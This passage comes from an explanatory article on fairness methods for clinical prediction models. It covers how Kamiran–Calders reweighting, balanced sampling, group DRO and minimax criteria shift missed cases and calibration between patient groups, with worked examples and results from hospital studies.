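For a sick minority patient, for example, the weight is 0.2 × 0.107 / 0.027 = 0.79. After weighting, the prevalence is 10.7% in both groups. The minority still counts for 2,000 patients out of 10,000. Unlike methods that give more weight to whichever group has the highest loss, the formula changes only the balance between sick and healthy patients within each group.

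### How the weights move predicted risks

Suppose 100 minority patients have identical features and 50 of them have the disease. In the weighted data they count as 39.6 cases and 51.6 non-cases, so a model that fits the weighted data will predict a 43% risk for patients whose true risk is 50%.

More generally, the weights multiply the odds of disease (cases divided by non-cases) by the case weight over the non-case weight. The group's size cancels out of that ratio, which leaves the odds of disease in the whole population divided by the odds in the group. On a logarithmic scale, the division becomes a subtraction:

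change in log-odds = log-odds of overall prevalence − log-odds of the group's prevalence

The shift in log-odds is ln(0.107/0.893) − ln(0.135/0.865), or about −0.26, for the minority and about +0.08 for the majority. Ionescu and colleagues derive it for a logistic regression that includes group membership as an input. It is exact only when the sample is large and the form of the model matches the data.

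Reweighting shifts the scores of everyone in a group by the same amount, so the ranking of patients within the group and the group's AUC do not change. A hospital that uses the reweighted model and treats patients above a predicted risk of 50% would make the same decisions with the ordinary model if it treated minority patients above 57% and majority patients above 48%. Under these conditions, reweighting is an indirect way of setting a different threshold for each group, and it also miscalibrates the scores.

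Reweighting shifts prevalence most in small groups because overall prevalence is weighted by group size. In the example, the overall prevalence of 10.7% is 0.7 points above the majority's but 2.8 points below the minority's. If the two groups were the same size, overall prevalence would be 11.75%, and the log-odds shifts would be −0.16 for the minority and +0.18 for the majority.

### A simulation of who pays

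Ionescu and colleagues, at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, tested the formula on synthetic patients so that bias in real records could not confuse the result. Each dataset had 10,000 patients, 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. A patient's outcome depended on group membership and on three other variables that were unrelated to group. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the patients, and the outcome occurred in about 7%, 10% or 13.5% of group A and 10% of group B, giving six conditions. The researchers repeated the simulation 3,000 times, each time training six kinds of classifier with and without the weights, and flagged every patient with a predicted risk of at least 50%.

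In the two conditions with equal prevalence, the weights were close to 1 and false negative rates changed by 0.1 percentage points or less. In the other four, reweighting raised the false negative rate of the group with more disease. These are the results for logistic regression:

| Group with more disease | Prevalence, this group and the other | Shift in log-odds | Change in false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
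|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% minority | 13.5% and 10% | −0.26 | +6.1 points | 82 |
| Half of patients | 13.5% and 10% | −0.16 | +3.6 points | 48 |
| Half of patients | 10% and 7% | −0.18 | +5.3 points | 53 |
| 80% majority | 10% and 7% | −0.07 | +2.0 points | 20 |

The size of the shift does not fully determine how much the false negative rate rises. The two rows with equal-sized groups have similar shifts, but the false negative rate rose by 3.6 points in one and 5.3 in the other. Ionescu and colleagues attribute this to the number of cases close to the threshold, where a small drop in predicted risk can cause the model to miss a case it would have found.

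Reweighting helped the group with the lower disease prevalence. When the minority had a prevalence of 7%, its false negative rate fell by 11.2 points and the gap between groups shrank from 15.8 points to 2.6. Only 15% of that reduction came from missing more of the majority's cases. When the minority had the higher prevalence, the gap shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but 74% of the reduction came from a rise in the minority's false negative rate. With groups of equal size, the share that came from a rise in false negatives was 42%.

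The method only partly achieved demographic parity. It roughly halved the difference in positive prediction rates, from 4.1 percentage points to 2.1 when group A had more disease. In the simulation, a patient in group A had log-odds 0.7 higher than an otherwise identical patient in group B, but the log-odds of the two groups' prevalences differed by only 0.34. As the algebra above shows, the weights remove only the 0.34, so the rest of the 0.7 difference remains.

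### Why overall accuracy does not show the cost

The averages that Ionescu and colleagues report for the higher-prevalence minority imply roughly the following for a population of 10,000:

| | Minority, before | Minority, after | Majority, before | Majority, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 270 | 270 | 800 | 800 |
| Missed cases | 83 | 99 | 328 | 311 |
| False alarms | 65 | 51 | 210 | 227 |
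| Wrong decisions | 148 | 150 | 538 | 538 |

The ordinary model misses 411 cases in total and the reweighted model misses 410. Reweighting shifts about 16 missed cases from the majority to a group a quarter of its size, and a similar number of false alarms from that group to the majority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier and condition.

A developer who checks only overall performance, as is common, would see nothing wrong. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, reviewed 20 studies of bias in models built on health records. Eight used only performance measures such as accuracy and AUC, and no fairness metric. Fifteen tried to reduce bias, mostly by changing how the data were prepared, for example by resampling or reweighting, and 12 of those reported better performance afterwards. No hospital had put any of the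 models into use.

Reweighting therefore slightly helped the majority, which had the larger share of missed cases, at the expense of the minority, which had more disease. A third way to define "worst off" is by the share of wrong decisions. By that measure the minority is again worse off (7.4% against 6.7%), but reweighting barely raised its share, because fewer false alarms nearly offset the extra missed cases.

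When the minority had less disease, it had the larger share of missed cases and gained a great deal from reweighting, while the majority lost a little. This pattern is general because the formula raises the scores of whichever group has less recorded disease, and that group usually has the larger share of missed cases when everyone faces the same threshold. Someone who uses missed cases to decide which group is worst off will therefore tend to see reweighting as helping that group, while someone who uses the burden of disease will see it as harming the worst-off group.

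The other classifiers showed the same pattern with different magnitudes. For a higher-prevalence minority, the false negative rate rose by between 3.9 points with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, and 6.2 points with a variant of logistic regression. For a higher-prevalence majority, it rose by 1.4 to 2.3 points. Before reweighting, the single decision tree was unusual in missing nearly equal shares of cases in the higher-prevalence minority and in the majority, with a gap of 0.3 points. Reweighting created a gap of 4.3 points to the minority's disadvantage. The minority was therefore worse off by the missed-cases measure as well, and the model became less fair by a standard the developer might have wanted to meet.

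### If the records undercount a group's illness

Ionescu and colleagues do not conclude that reweighting is always harmful, because their simulated outcomes were accurate and real ones often are not. Their main example of inaccurate outcomes is postpartum depression. American women from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened and treated for it, so a minority with more depression may appear in the records to have less. Reweighting would then move the minority's predicted risks in the right direction by raising them.

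In the simulation, the minority's true prevalence is 13.5%, but doctors record only about half of the cases, so the recorded prevalence is 7%. Reweighting raises the minority's log-odds by 0.32, which is less than half of the 0.73 needed to go from 7% to 13.5%. It also raises the scores of all minority patients alike, because the records don't show which patients the doctors overlooked.

Whether reweighting helps or harms therefore depends on how the developer defines the outcome, and studies of postpartum depression have had mixed results. The scoping review *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* describes a study of Medicaid enrollees in which reweighting reduced bias between Black and White women more than leaving race out of the model did. *Preparing for the bedside* tested the same weights in a model for an American health system, but acknowledged that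 the recorded rate of postpartum depression at the medical centre probably reflected who got treatment rather than who was ill.

In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), four of whom later worked on the simulation, used depression screening results as their outcome instead of diagnoses or prescriptions. Cedars-Sinai screens all patients after a live birth, and the data covered 19,430 patients. By this measure, depression was more common among minority patients than among non-Hispanic White patients, with odds of a positive screen 1.47 times as high on one questionnaire and 1.38 times as high on the other.

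The ordinary models' predictions reflected this difference. Averaged over models and groups, their false negative rate was 18.4 points lower for minority patients than for White patients. After reweighting, it was 1.8 points higher for minority patients, and the difference in positive predictions fell from 23.8 points to 2.2. This is a clear success by the usual fairness metrics, but Wong and colleagues warned that the weights could bias the models against minority patients again, because the formula raised the predicted risk of White patients, who were among the least likely to screen positive. They also cite evidence that low-income Black women report milder symptoms on such questionnaires than women with equivalent diagnoses. If so, the true prevalence among minority patients is even higher than the questionnaires show, and reweighting moves the predictions further from it.

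The models were weak even before reweighting, with AUCs of 0.610 to 0.635, and reweighting lowered the AUC by 0.004 to 0.026 in all six comparisons. The average differences between groups also do not distinguish cases newly missed among minority patients from cases newly found among White patients, so the study cannot confirm the 74% figure from the simulation.

Several features of the simulation limit how well its results apply to hospitals. The synthetic data were unusually easy to classify, with logistic regression reaching an AUC of 0.96, and the 50% threshold is higher than those doctors use when a missed case is dangerous. The researchers studied only two groups at a time and did not compare reweighting with other methods. Most importantly, their models used group membership as an input, and no other input was related to it, so a model without it could not have shifted the two groups'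 predictions separately. In real records, developers often remove race, but other variables stand in for it, and the effect of the weights is harder to predict.

### Pain after surgery

Davoudi, Sajdeya and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*, used the records of 14,263 patients who had orthopaedic surgery at the University of Florida to predict whether a patient's average pain on the day after the operation would exceed 4 on a scale of 0 to 10. It did for 61% of patients, and the model's AUC was 0.71. The researchers divided each group's performance by that of a reference group and called the model biased if the ratio was below 0.8 or above 1.25.

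Language was not a problem at first. Only 229 patients (1.6%) did not speak English, and the model treated them much like the others. After the researchers reweighted the records by language, all three ratios they reported left the acceptable range:

| Non-English speakers relative to English speakers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of high-pain patients found (equal opportunity) | 0.91 | 1.35 |
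| Accuracy | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| False positive rate | 0.84 | 0.29 |

The new disparity favours the small group. The model now finds a larger share of high-pain patients in that group than among English speakers, and raises relatively fewer false alarms there. At least part of the disparity comes from worse detection among English speakers. The original model found 82% of their high-pain cases, and the model now finds at most 74%, because with a ratio of 1.35, any higher figure would put the small group's share above 100%.

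The formula of Kamiran and Calders can hardly explain such a loss. English speakers make up 98% of the patients, so their prevalence is almost the same as the overall prevalence, and the formula would give all their records weights within half a percent of 1. Davoudi and colleagues describe weights based on the number of patients in each group, which could instead mean that the two groups get equal total weight. Each non-English speaker would then count about 61 times as much as an English speaker, and the whole model could shift to fit those few patients. Other variables may also contribute, as the researchers suggest that weighting by language may have changed the distribution of other patient attributes in the training data. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 229 non-English speakers, and an accuracy ratio of 1.30 is surprisingly high for a model that was correct for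 about 67% of patients overall.

Weights based on the deprivation of a patient's neighbourhood reduced the disparity between richer and poorer areas but worsened the disparity by race. Before reweighting, the model's only racial bias was in the false positive rate, which was 1.36 times as high for non-White patients as for White patients. Afterwards that bias remained, and the model was also racially biased in the share of patients it predicted to have high pain. Weights based on race improved the results for race. A developer who reweights for one attribute therefore needs to check every other attribute that matters, since a gain for poorer patients may come with a loss for another group to which many of them belong.

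### Leaving treatment for opioid addiction

A much larger study, *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026), comes close to the simulation's worst case, a minority with a higher recorded prevalence. It used 366,825 records of American outpatients who received medication for opioid addiction between 2015 and 2019. One outcome was leaving treatment early by dropping out or losing contact, which happened in 54% of cases. The rate was 60% among Black patients, who made up 16% of the records, and 53% among White patients. By the formula above, reweighting by race lowers the log-odds of leaving early by about 0.25 for Black patients and raises them by about 0.05 for White patients, close to the shifts for the simulated minority and majority.

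Wang and colleagues trained four kinds of model and reported the difference between the groups' false positive rates, as well as the ratio of the lower rate to the higher. Readers can estimate each group's rate from these two figures. A false positive here is a patient whom the model flags as likely to leave early but who does not.

| Model | Black patients, before | White patients, before | Both groups, after reweighting |
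|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 65% | 35% | 41–42% |
| Random forest | 54% | 28% | 32–36% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 57% | 30% | 34–37% |
| Neural network | 57% | 28% | 37–41% |

In all four models, false alarms fell sharply for Black patients and rose for White patients. These changes were far larger than in the simulation, although the log-odds shifted by about the same amount. This is probably because the models predict poorly, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.69. Many patients have predicted risks near the threshold, so a small shift changes the decision for many of them.

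The ordinary models also found a larger share of the Black patients who left treatment early. Logistic regression found about 82% of them, compared with 57% of the White patients who left early. After reweighting, the lower of the two groups' shares was 95% to 98% of the higher one, depending on the model. Lowering a group's scores reduces both its false alarms and the cases found, so unless the new models ranked Black patients much better than the old ones, they must have missed more of the Black patients who left early.

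Whether Black patients gained from reweighting depends on what a clinic does with a flag. Wang and colleagues treat false alarms as a burden because they can lead to unnecessary monitoring and stigma. But they also propose that clinics use the predictions to offer reminders, counselling, help with transport and support from people in recovery. If a flag brings such help, the ordinary model directed more of it to the group that left treatment more often, and reweighting took some of it away. The data include who left treatment but not what the flags led to, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

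The results for other groups were mixed. After reweighting by ethnicity, the false positive rates of Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients still differed by 1.2 to 5.2 points, and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher rose from 0.66–0.74 to 0.87–0.96. Some of these improvements came from a higher false positive rate in one group or both.

The gap between patients over 55 and younger patients shrank from 10.8 to 2.6 points with logistic regression and from 8.7 to 0.4 with the random forest. It widened from 5.3 to 7.5 points with gradient-boosted trees and from 4.4 to 7.4 with the neural network. Yet for the latter two models, the ratio of the lowest to the highest false positive rate across three age bands improved, from 0.76 to 0.89 and from 0.81 to 0.87. A developer could describe either model as fairer or less fair to older patients after reweighting, depending on which measure they reported.

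Age mattered more for the other outcome, staying in treatment for over 180 days. About half of the patients aged 55 or over stayed that long, compared with 35% of those aged 18 to 24. The ordinary models predicted long stays far more often for older patients, whose false positive rate was 33 to 46 percentage points higher than that of younger patients. Reweighting cut this gap to between 1.7 and 3.6 points. But among patients who did stay, the share predicted correctly still varied substantially by age. The lowest age band's share was 68% to 86% of the highest band's, up from 17% to 33% before reweighting.

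Wang and colleagues also trained models without the sensitive attributes as inputs. Overall performance hardly changed, and differences between the groups remained. Other variables in the records evidently contain much of the same information. For example, among the patients whom the gradient-boosted model wrongly flagged as likely to leave early, 84% of Black patients were unemployed, compared with 73% of White patients.

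## Giving the worst-off group more weight

The Kamiran–Calders weights do not change each group's total influence on the model. A developer who thinks a small group has too little influence can increase it, most simply by balanced sampling. Neural networks are trained on small batches of records, and balanced sampling puts the same number of patients from each group in every batch.

Black patients made up 3.9% of the Stanford inpatients that Pfohl and colleagues studied, and White patients made up 52.5%. Balanced sampling across five racial and ethnic groups draws a fifth of every batch from each group, so a Black patient's record counts 5.2 times as much as under pooled training and a White patient's 0.38 times as much.

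These weights depend only on group size, so they don't change during training, and a small group gets extra weight even if the model already predicts well for it. For the five invented models described earlier, balanced sampling gives the two groups equal weight and so selects Middle.

### Group DRO, step by step

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) sets the weights according to how badly the model is doing in each group. Its goal is minimax fairness, which means making the largest group loss as small as possible. Pfohl and colleagues used an algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020. It repeats four steps:

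1. Compute the average loss ℓ of each group in the current batch.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × ℓ), where η (eta) is a positive number that controls how fast the weights move.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model's parameters slightly to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses.

Here are two rounds with invented losses. Both groups start with a weight of 0.5, and η is 1.

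| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: loss | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Old weight × exp(loss) | 0.675 | 0.911 |
| New weight | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Round 2: loss after one training step | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Old weight × exp(loss) | 0.586 | 0.947 |
| New weight | 0.38 | 0.62 |

After two rounds with gaps in loss of 0.30 and 0.18, B's weight is exp(0.30 + 0.18), or about 1.62, times A's. Because the weights depend on the sum of all past gaps, they keep changing until the model closes the gap or B has nearly all the weight. Even with η at 0.01, a lasting gap of 0.3 would give B twenty times A's weight after 1,000 steps, and Pfohl and colleagues allowed up to 15,000 steps.

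The worst group can end up with all the weight because a weighted average of group losses is never larger than the largest of them. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), which groups patients by the clinical tests they have had, interprets the weights as the mix of patients a hospital might see in future. Under this interpretation, group DRO finds the model that does best under the least favourable mix. Among the five invented models, it selects Equal, whose largest error is 14%, compared with 16% for Middle and 20% for Pooled.

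### Correcting the loss for prevalence

Step 2 uses the raw loss, which mostly tracks prevalence, as explained earlier. A short calculation shows how strongly. Suppose a model knows nothing about individual patients and gives everyone in a group that group's death rate, p. Its average loss is the entropy of the outcome,

−p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p).

At Stanford, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.7% of those aged 18 to 30, so the outcome entropies were 0.171 and 0.041. The pooled model ranked patients equally poorly in both groups, with an AUC of 0.73, but raw group DRO would concentrate on the older group because its entropy is higher.

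Pfohl and colleagues tried several corrections to step 2. One subtracts the group's entropy from its loss. If the model's loss were 0.150 for the oldest patients and 0.038 for the youngest, the corrected values would be −0.021 and −0.003. The youngest group would then get the extra weight, because the model improves less on predicting the group's average risk for everyone in it. Two other corrections add a term that depends on group size, since a network may overfit small groups faster. A fourth version replaces the loss in step 2 with 1 − AUC but keeps the ordinary loss in step 4, because training a model only to rank patients would not calibrate it.

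Subtracting the entropy removes only the effect of prevalence. Two groups with the same death rate can still differ in how predictable death is, for example because one group's records are less complete. Minimax regret instead subtracts from each group's loss the lowest loss that any available model achieves in that group. The difference is the group's regret, and training minimises the largest regret.

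### When the weights matter

Suppose some patients in groups A and B have identical test results, but their true risk is 10% in A and 30% in B. Four in five of these patients are in A. A model that cannot distinguish the groups must predict the same risk for all of them, and that prediction depends on the training method.

| Training method | Predicted risk | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
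| Pooled | 14% for both | 0.332 | 0.695 |
| Minimax regret | 19% for both | 0.358 | 0.643 |
| Balanced sampling | 20% for both | 0.362 | 0.639 |
| Group DRO | 30% for both | 0.441 | 0.611 |
| Any of these, if the model can distinguish the groups | 10% for A, 30% for B | 0.325 | 0.611 |

Every increase in B's weight moves the shared prediction towards B's true risk and away from A's. Group DRO moves it all the way to B's true risk, because B's loss is higher than A's even at that point. Doctors using that model would triple their estimate of the risk for patients in group A.

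The conflict disappears if the model can distinguish the groups, either from a recorded attribute or from other variables that stand in for it. The model can then predict 10% for A and 30% for B, and changing the weights does not change either prediction as long as both weights are positive. A large network may also fit the training records of every group almost perfectly. The losses are then close to zero, and multiplying them by different weights has little effect on the model. In either case, reweighting adds no information, so counting each death five times in a group with few deaths gives the model no new examples to learn from.

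Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, similarly argue for worst-case training because, in models of limited capacity, concentrating on the worst-off group reduces the disparity. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), how well the groups separated in a network's internal representation of the data predicted how sensitive a group's results were to its share of the training records, across several datasets and models. The paper also contradicts the common assumption that adding records from a poorly served group always helps that group.

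### Five hospital tasks

The main test in hospital records is still the 2022 study by Pfohl and colleagues. Three of its five tasks used the Stanford data to predict, at admission, the same outcomes as in the 2020 study of penalties: death in hospital, a long stay and readmission. The other two predicted deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of data, for 21,139 patients at a Boston hospital and 30,680 patients in a collection from many American hospitals. The researchers grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity, and compared pooled training with four alternatives:

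- a separate model for each group, trained only on that group's records;
- balanced sampling;
- ordinary training, but choosing the final model by its result in the worst group;
- the five versions of group DRO, with and without balanced sampling.

They tested every model on a quarter of the patients, whose records they had set aside. With few exceptions, none of the alternatives improved on pooled training overall, for the worst group or for any other group. These are the main exceptions in predicting death at Stanford:

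| Method | Group | Change from pooled training | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | Black patients | calibration error −0.0035 | −0.0089 to −0.0005 |
| Separate models | ages 18–30 | calibration error −0.0030 | −0.0052 to −0.0006 |
| Separate models | ages 30–45 | calibration error −0.0027 | −0.0044 to −0.0016 |
| Group DRO | ages 75–90 | calibration error −0.0037 | −0.0057 to −0.0005 |
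| Choosing by worst-group AUC | women | AUC +0.007 | 0.0002 to 0.015 |
| Choosing by worst-group AUC | "other" race or ethnicity | AUC +0.013 | 0.0025 to 0.027 |

Calibration error here is the average distance between predicted risk and observed frequency. The pooled model served Black patients badly on this measure, with an error of 0.65 percentage points, and balanced sampling roughly halved it. The gains in AUC went to groups that were already doing well. Women had an AUC of 0.85 to begin with, against 0.78 for men. Choosing models this way also made calibration worse overall.

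Some of these exceptions are probably due to chance. With 13 groups, three measures and several methods, this task alone involved well over a hundred comparisons, and several intervals have limits close to zero.

When the researchers grouped patients by age, group DRO also did harm, raising loss and calibration error and lowering AUC, particularly in the younger groups. The version guided by AUC did the most damage, and the version that subtracts entropy did the least. Noise may explain part of this, because a weight that depends on very few deaths will fluctuate. Each batch of 512 patients contained on average fewer than one death among patients aged 18 to 30, whether or not the sampling was balanced.

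The case for replacing pooled training was even weaker on the other tasks. In predicting long stays, separate models for each group and some versions of group DRO improved overall calibration but not loss. In predicting readmission, no method improved on pooled training. In intensive care, pooled models performed best overall, for the worst-off group and for each group individually.

The networks in this study were large, and the Stanford models had age, sex, race and ethnicity among their inputs. Weights should matter least under these conditions. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that smaller models, smaller datasets or extreme imbalance might show benefits that their experiments could not. Their estimates for small groups were also imprecise. Only about 160 of the Black patients at Stanford died, roughly 40 of them in the test set, and the AUC for Black patients could have been from 0.77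 to 0.87. The results therefore do not rule out modest gains for such groups.

Pfohl and colleagues concluded that improving a model for a group may require more patients from that group, or new measurements that make the outcome easier to predict. They concluded that alternative training methods are unlikely to improve on pooled training, but not that pooled training is fair enough.

A developer may have data on very few patients from some groups. In an example about acute kidney injury, *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* reports that a standard calculation recommends at least 511 patients for the model. A random sample of that size would contain about 370 White, 40 Black and 13 Asian patients. Balanced sampling could make the Asian patients count as much as the White ones, but the model would still have data on only 13 Asian patients.

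### Tests since 2025

A benchmark of image classifiers by Tan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026. It tested about a dozen methods, including group DRO and resampling, on seven datasets, two of them of skin lesions. The researchers tuned the pooled model unusually thoroughly, trying many settings and keeping the version that came closest to the best result observed for each group. Most of the fairness methods did not significantly outperform it. The exception was a method that combines several ways of altering the training images, which narrowed gaps between groups without reducing accuracy. The choice of optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) and its learning rate affected both accuracy and fairness, so a study that compares a fairness method with a carelessly tuned pooled model can report a gain that better tuning would also have produced.

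Do, Ranganath and colleagues (2026) report the clearest gains from group DRO in clinical data in *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models*. They trained a network on the records of 418,968 American men who had their prostate removed because of cancer, to predict how long each would live. To keep the smaller groups from dominating the training, they included the whole population as an additional group in the maximum. The C-index in the table is the equivalent of AUC for survival times. Here it is the probability that, of two patients in the same group, the one with the higher predicted risk dies sooner.

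| | C-index, pooled | C-index, group DRO | Calibration error, pooled | Calibration error, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.690 | 0.688 | 0.429 | 0.439 |
| Black | 0.681 | 0.693 | 0.518 | 0.299 |
| Hispanic | 0.685 | 0.687 | 0.385 | 0.345 |
| Asian | 0.667 | 0.668 | 0.363 | 0.413 |
| Other | 0.676 | 0.688 | 0.379 | 0.293 |

Black patients had the worst calibration under pooled training and gained the most from group DRO. Asian patients had the lowest C-index and gained almost nothing. Calibration got worse for both Asian and White patients. Group DRO thus met the worst-off standard on either measure, but failed the every-group standard on calibration.

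The gain for Black patients could affect their care. Among the quarter of patients with the highest risk according to the pooled model, Black patients died significantly sooner than the others. A hospital that used this model to allocate supportive care would have overlooked some Black patients who needed it as much as the patients selected. When group DRO was used to predict risk, the difference was no longer significant. Do and colleagues also tested a penalty on differences between the groups' average predicted risks, but it helped Black patients less than group DRO did and worsened calibration for Hispanic, Asian and other patients.

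The result does not necessarily contradict Pfohl and colleagues. The network had only 32 units in each layer and did not have race as an input, so it was closer to the model that must give two groups a shared prediction. An earlier study of the same surgery, which Do and colleagues cite, tried balanced data and separate models for each race, and neither helped the groups the model served worst.

The pooled model was also a weak baseline. Do and colleagues describe a single set of network settings and no search for better ones. The overall Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted survival probabilities, was 0.287 for both the pooled model and group DRO, which is worse than the 0.25 from predicting a 50% chance of survival for everyone. The large improvement in calibration for Black patients was therefore measured against predictions that no hospital should use, and it might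 have been smaller against a better-calibrated pooled model.

Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, set out to improve calibration and missed cases directly. They predicted which emergency patients would be admitted, using 160,016 visits to a Boston hospital for adults and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital. They tested two methods on groups formed by combining race, ethnicity and gender:

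- Multicalibration adjusts the predictions of a finished model. It divides each group into bands of predicted risk, compares the average prediction in each band with the observed admission rate, and corrects the predictions until no band is off by more than one percentage point.
- FOMO (fairness-oriented multiobjective optimisation) works during training. It looks for models that combine a low false negative rate in the worst group with high balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of admitted and discharged patients whom the model classifies correctly.

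Lett and colleagues chose FOMO's target, rather than a gap between groups, to avoid levelling down. Both methods produced modest gains:

| Average over the combined groups | Ordinary model | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, adults (multicalibration) | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| Calibration error, children (multicalibration) | 0.111 | 0.080 |
| False negative rate, adults (FOMO) | 14.2% | 12.5% |
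| False negative rate, children (FOMO) | 10.8% | 10.2% |

Correcting for ethnicity and gender one at a time achieved less than correcting for the combined groups. Among adults, it lowered the false negative rate only to 13.2%. American Indian or Alaska Native men, who made up 0.1% of the patients, had a false negative rate of 21.8% after separate correction and 20.6% after correction for the combined groups.

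Overall AUC stayed within 0.01 of the ordinary models, so the ranking of patients hardly changed, and FOMO probably reduced missed admissions mostly by flagging more patients in some groups. At the children's hospital, it also reduced the precision of the flags (the share of flagged patients who are admitted) at very strict thresholds. The additional false alarms matter because, as Lett and colleagues note, needless admissions crowd the department and harm waiting patients.

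This agrees with the hospital study more than it seems to, because most of the exceptions Pfohl and colleagues found were also improvements in calibration, without a better ranking of patients by risk. Correcting predicted risks for a group is easier than learning to tell its sick and healthy members apart.

The emergency models also learned from past admission decisions, which may be another biased measure of patients' need, since doctors at the adult hospital admitted 39% of White patients and 14% of Black patients.

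### Groups that the developer did not list

All the methods described so far require a list of groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that group DRO gives no control over the loss of a group missing from that list. For some omitted group, it either does no better than pooled training or allows a solution with a higher loss. Correcting for ethnicity and gender separately creates a mild version of this problem, because it omits their combinations.

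Li and colleagues consider training without group labels. The developer assumes only that every group makes up at least some share α of the patients, and trains on the share α with the highest losses. No group of at least that size can have a higher average loss than these patients, so reducing their average loss lowers the limit on every group's average loss.

Selecting the patients with the highest losses may work badly for rare outcomes. About 2% of the Stanford inpatients died, and an unexpected death produces a far higher loss than almost any survivor. If α were 4%, the selected patients would include nearly all the deaths, and training would mainly give more weight to deaths in every group. Li and colleagues also object to relying on loss alone, because training on a high-loss record may not improve the model. They weight each record by how much training on it would reduce the highest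 losses, and use the same information to remove outliers.

*DuetMoE* (2026), a method for medical images, combines both approaches. It gives every listed group equal weight, and within each group it shifts weight towards the patients with the highest losses, up to a set limit. This partly protects a poorly served minority inside a listed group. If the limit is zero, this is ordinary group balancing.

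### What the theorems guarantee

*M²FGB* (Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2025) proves a version of the "no unnecessary harm" theorem for minimax fairness, and credits that version to *Minimax Pareto Fairness*. It states that the minimax model's loss in every group is no higher than that of any model with equal losses across groups. A model with loss c in every group has a largest group loss of c. The minimax model has the smallest possible largest group loss, so none of its group losses can exceed c.

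The theorem compares group DRO with models that equalise losses, which can perform very badly. For the patients whose risk is 10% in A and 30% in B, the only shared prediction with equal losses is 50%, which gives both groups a loss of 0.693. Group DRO's losses of 0.441 for A and 0.611 for B are both lower, so the theorem holds, even though A's loss is higher than the 0.332 it had under pooled training.

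Compared with the pooled model, minimax fairness guarantees only that the group with the highest loss under pooled training does no worse. This is because the largest group loss under minimax fairness cannot exceed the largest under the pooled model. The guarantee meets the worst-off standard if "worst off" means having the highest loss. It applies to the training data and assumes that training finds the minimum.

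The guarantee does not cover the other groups. Once the worst group's loss is as low as it can go, changes in their losses no longer affect the objective. In the same example, a model that can distinguish the groups could predict 40% for A instead of 10%, and the largest loss would still be B's 0.611. Pereira and colleagues therefore minimise a mixture of the average loss and the worst group's loss, so that errors in every group still count. The whole-population group that Do and colleagues added has a similar purpose.

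Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, argue that absolute losses are the wrong thing to compare when some groups are easier to predict than others. They measure each group's relative improvement,

(default loss − model's loss) / (default loss − lowest achievable loss for the group),

where the default is a simple predictor, such as the average outcome for everyone. A value of 0 means that the model does no better for the group than the default, and 1 means that it does as well as a model built for that group alone. Training then maximises the smallest value across groups.

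Their no-harm theorem guarantees that no group does worse than under the default, provided that the default is one of the models that training could select. The default scores 0 in every group, so the highest achievable minimum across groups is at least 0, and no group can score below 0.

Minimax regret can give a group worse predictions than the default, as Han and colleagues show with census data from North Dakota. They predicted workers' incomes from age, which was about ten times as informative for non-white workers as for white workers. If a model can reduce white workers' loss by at most 1 unit from the default of predicting the average income for everyone, it can reduce non-white workers' loss by up to 10 units. Minimax regret gave non-white workers a relative improvement of 82% and white workers one of −74%, so white workers would have had better predictions from the default. The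 method still did well by its own criterion, because the regrets were nearly equal, at 1.74 units for white workers and 1.8 for non-white workers. Maximin relative improvement gave both groups 57%.

This problem arose with income data and a simple linear model, but hospital data could produce it too. The entropy for Stanford patients aged 75 to 90 was about four times that for patients aged 18 to 30, so a model has much more loss to remove in the older group. A method that compares absolute loss may then make predictions worse for the younger group in exchange for gains in the older group that are large only because death is more common there. Han and colleagues found that the possible gains of the two groups were within about 25% of each other in only 27% of their 400 combinations of state, grouping and input. They leave open whether their results extend to networks with more parameters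 than the data can determine.

A hospital would rather know whether any group does worse than under the pooled model. The proof by Han and colleagues would still work with the pooled model as the default, but it would guarantee almost nothing. The pooled model is normally on the Pareto frontier, so no model of the same kind can have a lower loss in every group. The smallest improvement across groups can therefore be at most 0, which the pooled model already achieves. In the example with risks of 10% and 30%, the pooled prediction is the average risk, 14%, and any other shared prediction makes one of the groups worse off.

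Getting more than that requires a more flexible model than the pooled one. Tan and colleagues, in their 2025 work on demographic experts, aim for the every-group standard, but give each group its own classifier on top of a shared network. This corresponds to the last row of the table of predicted risks, where the model distinguishes A from B and both groups have a lower loss than under pooled training. The hospital must then know each patient's group when it makes a prediction and have enough records from the smallest group to train that group's classifier.

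## Removing training records, or weighting them separately for each group

Group DRO and the Kamiran–Calders weights give the same weight to all records in a group, or in a combination of group and outcome. A developer can instead judge records one by one and delete those that make the predictions worse for a particular group. A developer can also train one model per group and give the same record a different weight in each.

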